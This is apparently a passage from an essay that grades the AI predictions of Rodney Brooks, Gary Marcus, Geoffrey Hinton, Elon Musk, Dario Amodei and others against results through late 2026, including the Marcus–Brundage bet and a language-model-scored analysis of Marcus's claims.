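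Brooks was too optimistic about several kinds of robot. He had hoped that by about 2025 a laboratory would demonstrate a robot carrying a parcel from a van to inside the front door, but he now doubts that this will happen this decade. He also expected that by 2025 people would be using a conversational agent that had a long memory and did not fall into obvious repeated patterns. ChatGPT met the second condition, but in January 2026 he thought such systems still needed some form of lasting memory.

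Brooks's best-known success in AI is harder to judge. In 2018 he predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, already described in published papers, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts language models as that thing, since they became famous in 2023 and rely on a design published in 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be. It is also doubtful that language models are "beyond deep learning", because, as he explains in the same scorecard, they are deep neural networks.

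Six of the 14 entries on robotics and AI in Brooks's scorecard are about what researchers, journalists and investors would think. The other eight describe robots, the conversational agent and a machine with the continuous existence of a mouse. None covers when a machine would write a working program or prove a theorem. He could therefore keep a good record throughout the rise of language models without having foreseen what they would do.

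In January 2026 he wrote that a language model does not really answer a question but "gives something that sounds like an answer". When he first used ChatGPT, it gave him detailed instructions for Apple software functions that did not exist. He thought more training would not necessarily fix this, and that companies would have to surround the models with mechanisms that control them. He saw "real progress" in programming assistants, which he called a narrow field. He forecast that from 2026 to 2035, models able to explain which data led to their answers will be "key" to good products, but this can't be scored until "key" is defined.

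### Marcus's 16 out of 17

At the start of 2025, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus listed 17 predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. At the end of the year Marcus counted 16 of the 17 as correct. They included:

- "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year".
- "Reasoning flubs will continue to haunt generative AI".
- Agents will be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases".
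- "Less than 10% of the work force will be replaced by AI".
- "Copyright lawsuits over generative AI will continue throughout the year".

Most of these predictions look correct, but several were very safe. The second would have held even if models had made a tenth as many reasoning mistakes as before. Losing 10% of all jobs to AI within a year would have been an enormous shock that few economists expected. Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving in 2025, though that figure dates from October, when little of the year was left.

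Marcus's prediction about agents made an exception for very narrow uses. By December 2025 Karpathy was leaving about 80% of his programming to agents. Marcus could say that programming falls under the exception, but it employs millions of people.

Most experts considered some of Marcus's predictions safe, but some enthusiasts had predicted the opposite. Taylor records that one programmer offered to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and that another enthusiast predicted an agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs once it had improved for six months. Marcus was right to contradict them, and in doing so he corrected a popular mistake.

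The count of 16 also leaves out the eight predictions Marcus was less sure of. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when valuations of major AI companies began to fall. At the end of the year he was still writing that they might rise before they fell. He had already admitted being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when OpenAI raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion.

Other sceptics have made worse predictions about business. In November 2024 the writer Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Luu points out that Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2024 and again in 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron had relied partly on an outside estimate that fewer people were using Facebook, which would not have shown that Meta was in financial trouble even if it had been right.

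### The problems Marcus set for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Marcus's predictions about particular weaknesses have been less accurate than his predictions about weakness in general. In January 2020 he published a set of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. Scott Alexander's essay *My Bet* reprints many of them. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and then adds another, and GPT-2 answered that there were five. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, GPT-3 solved most of these problems. Marcus then wrote 15 new ones that GPT-3 failed, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

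Marcus took GPT-2's mistakes as a clear sign that it was time to invest in different approaches. But the next two models used much the same approach on a larger scale, so the mistakes were poor evidence for that conclusion.

Marcus had a stronger case when he said that the next model would have faults of its own. In an exchange reprinted in Scott Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he offered to bet that he and a colleague would find many failures of physical and causal reasoning within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. Alexander himself claimed that the next version would fix most of the known mistakes, so both men could be right.

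### His predictions for 2026

The first prediction on Marcus's list for 2026 was that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he doubted that many people would publicly disagree. By autumn, the president of OpenAI and the co-founder of Nvidia were both claiming that AGI was already here. The prediction still holds under stricter definitions of AGI, but his expectation of little public disagreement proved wrong within the year.

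Marcus's forecast that household humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product" has held up. Brooks, who has sold thousands of humanoid robots, wrote in the summer that the "homes" in companies' videos were film sets with wide, clear walkways and no people. Marcus also expected more work on world models and on hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules. The $1 billion that LeCun's company raised supports this, though Marcus did not say how much more work would count.

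Marcus also predicted that 2025 would be remembered as the year the AI bubble peaked. On 5 November 2026 he announced that the bubble "may finally have popped". If he is right, it probably kept growing for most of 2026 and did not peak in 2025. He had hedged the original prediction by saying that valuations might rise first and that 2025 would look like the beginning of the end only in hindsight.

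Last, he predicted that his 2026 predictions would be less accurate than his 2025 ones, because the field had become more open to new ideas. This prediction will come true if enough of the others fail.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

A bet forces both sides to agree on the wording beforehand. At the end of 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

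- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
- Do the same with a new novel.
- Write short biographies without inventing facts.
- Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.
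- Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar.
- Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Turn any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. When Taylor graded the prediction, she agreed with him and thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Marcus an 85.5% chance of winning the whole bet.

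The results of 2026 have improved Brundage's chances. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though these are much smaller than commercial video games. Programming agents and mathematical systems have also become much better. But even if machines do all seven of the tasks that are ordinary professional or everyday work, Brundage needs them to do at least one of the other three, which would deserve a major prize, to win the bet. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might not count, because there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics and Marcus could say that a proof is not a scientific discovery.

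### An analysis of 2,218 claims

A much larger assessment of Marcus's record appeared in March 2026. For *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. davegoldblatt found that more of the checkable claims were right than wrong, and that the specific technical ones were right most often.

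In the discussion copied on the news site frontpage, davegoldblatt explained that the main scores came from the language model Claude, which used its own judgement and kept no record of its reasons or sources for each verdict. A second model, ChatGPT, cross-checked the scores, relying largely on AI companies' own documents. No person verified the verdicts. Having language models decide whether someone's criticisms of language models are fair is also circular, as davegoldblatt acknowledged.

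Many of the claims were not worth marking. One reader found that the claims marked as supported included the statement that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. The collection also contains about 120 claims about hallucination, in which language models invent facts, but these mostly repeat one opinion.

The analysis is more useful for comparing subjects than for measuring accuracy. Claude judged 57% of the hallucination claims supported and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble contradicted. The second figure is consistent with Marcus's admission about investors, but some of the bubble claims may have been early. If the market did turn in November, someone would now have to judge them again. davegoldblatt thought the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", which Marcus made more often even as contradictions accumulated.

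### Hinton, Musk and Amodei

Enthusiasts have also made many safe predictions, but the ones people remember are bold and have short deadlines.

| Forecaster | Exact words | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Radiologists are still needed |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Mostly false, according to Taylor |
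| Elon Musk, 2025 | "If it doesn't happen this year, next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met by late 2026 on his own definition |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False in the relevant sense, according to Taylor |

Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. A program that reads scans better than a doctor would fulfil half of what he said but, for the reason Narayanan gave, it would not justify closing radiology training schemes.

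Musk's 2024 forecast has no agreed test. Taylor notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge, since a system can beat everyone at some tasks and lose to a child at others. Musk's 2025 forecast was about "digital superintelligence", which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything". This definition is much clearer, and it makes the forecast much easier to refute, because a single mental task at which some person still does better is enough. Musk also made a larger claim in 2025 and set the deadline a year later.

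Amodei made his forecast in March 2025 and gave it three to six months to come true. He could have meant all the code in the world, the code at leading companies or the code at his own. Taylor marks the forecast false and rejects the number of lines as a measure. Even by that lenient measure, Anthropic put the figure for its own code at 80% in 2026, well after the deadline. Amodei's forecast was therefore too early for his own company, and further off if he meant all the code in the world.

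Still, he was right about the direction when many programmers thought the idea absurd. A manager who ignored him in March 2025 would have been surprised by the end of the year, when Karpathy changed how he worked, but laying off the programmers by September would have been a worse mistake.

Another enthusiast did better with a narrower claim. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would be able to work on their own for full eight-hour days by the middle of 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about 12 hours. His date was at least close, but the prediction came true only if "able to work" means succeeding half the time rather than reliably.

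### Researchers who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter switched sides in the debate in about a year. In June 2022 he described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. He concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about.

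In a 2023 interview, Douglas Hofstadter said that the progress of AI had upset some of his deepest beliefs and frightened him. He had assumed that machines able to rival human thought were very far away. He changed his mind after a series of successes that came faster and faster, from chess and Go to translation and then the newest language models. He had also believed for decades that thinking needs loops, in which a system's activity feeds back into itself, and had not expected so much from a network that passes signals in only one direction. He did not claim to understand why it worked.

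François Chollet also changed his forecast because of results. In 2025 he said that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He had always argued that intelligence means adapting to new problems, and models such as o3 had begun to do this while working on a task. He didn't have to change his definition of intelligence, because he had said in advance what would impress him.

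Taylor marked one of her own predictions as false. In 2023 she had written out a word puzzle that required exact numbers of repeated words, which models could not solve. She expected that a later model might solve that particular puzzle but would probably fail at something similar that people found easy. She later wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from models trained to reason.

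Others have become more cautious. Marcus names Ilya Sutskever, whose work at OpenAI did much to popularise scaling, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward. Sutskever grew more cautious because models' test results exceeded their ability to generalise, and he now expects a system that can learn as well as a person in five to twenty years. Sutton does not expect the leading systems of the next decade to be language models. He never much admired them, so he may have become more outspoken rather than changed his mind.

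### Which claims each side gets right

Sceptics have been most accurate when they predicted that a weakness would remain or that a whole job would take longer to automate. Hallucinations continued, household robots did not arrive, and radiologists kept working. Enthusiasts have done best on tasks with a clear test, especially in programming and mathematics, but even there they have often expected results sooner than they came.

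Sceptics and enthusiasts both do badly when they make predictions that a single exception can disprove. Musk's prediction that AI will be better than "any human at anything" is wrong if one person is still better at one thing. A sceptic who says that language models cannot solve a certain kind of problem is wrong as soon as one model does. It is safer to predict that models will still fail at something, or that some model will succeed at a particular task. Both predictions can be true of the same system, which helps to explain how sceptics and enthusiasts can each feel vindicated by the same year's results.

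A good prediction names something that the other side doubts. Taylor's collection includes a bet between Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, and the mathematician Daniel Litt. Besiroglu bet in 2025 that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the best mathematics journals, for at most $100,000 each. Litt gave him odds of three to one, so Besiroglu should profit on average if his chance of winning is above 25%. If mathematicians confirm the strongest results announced in the autumn of 2026, the main remaining question may be what they cost.
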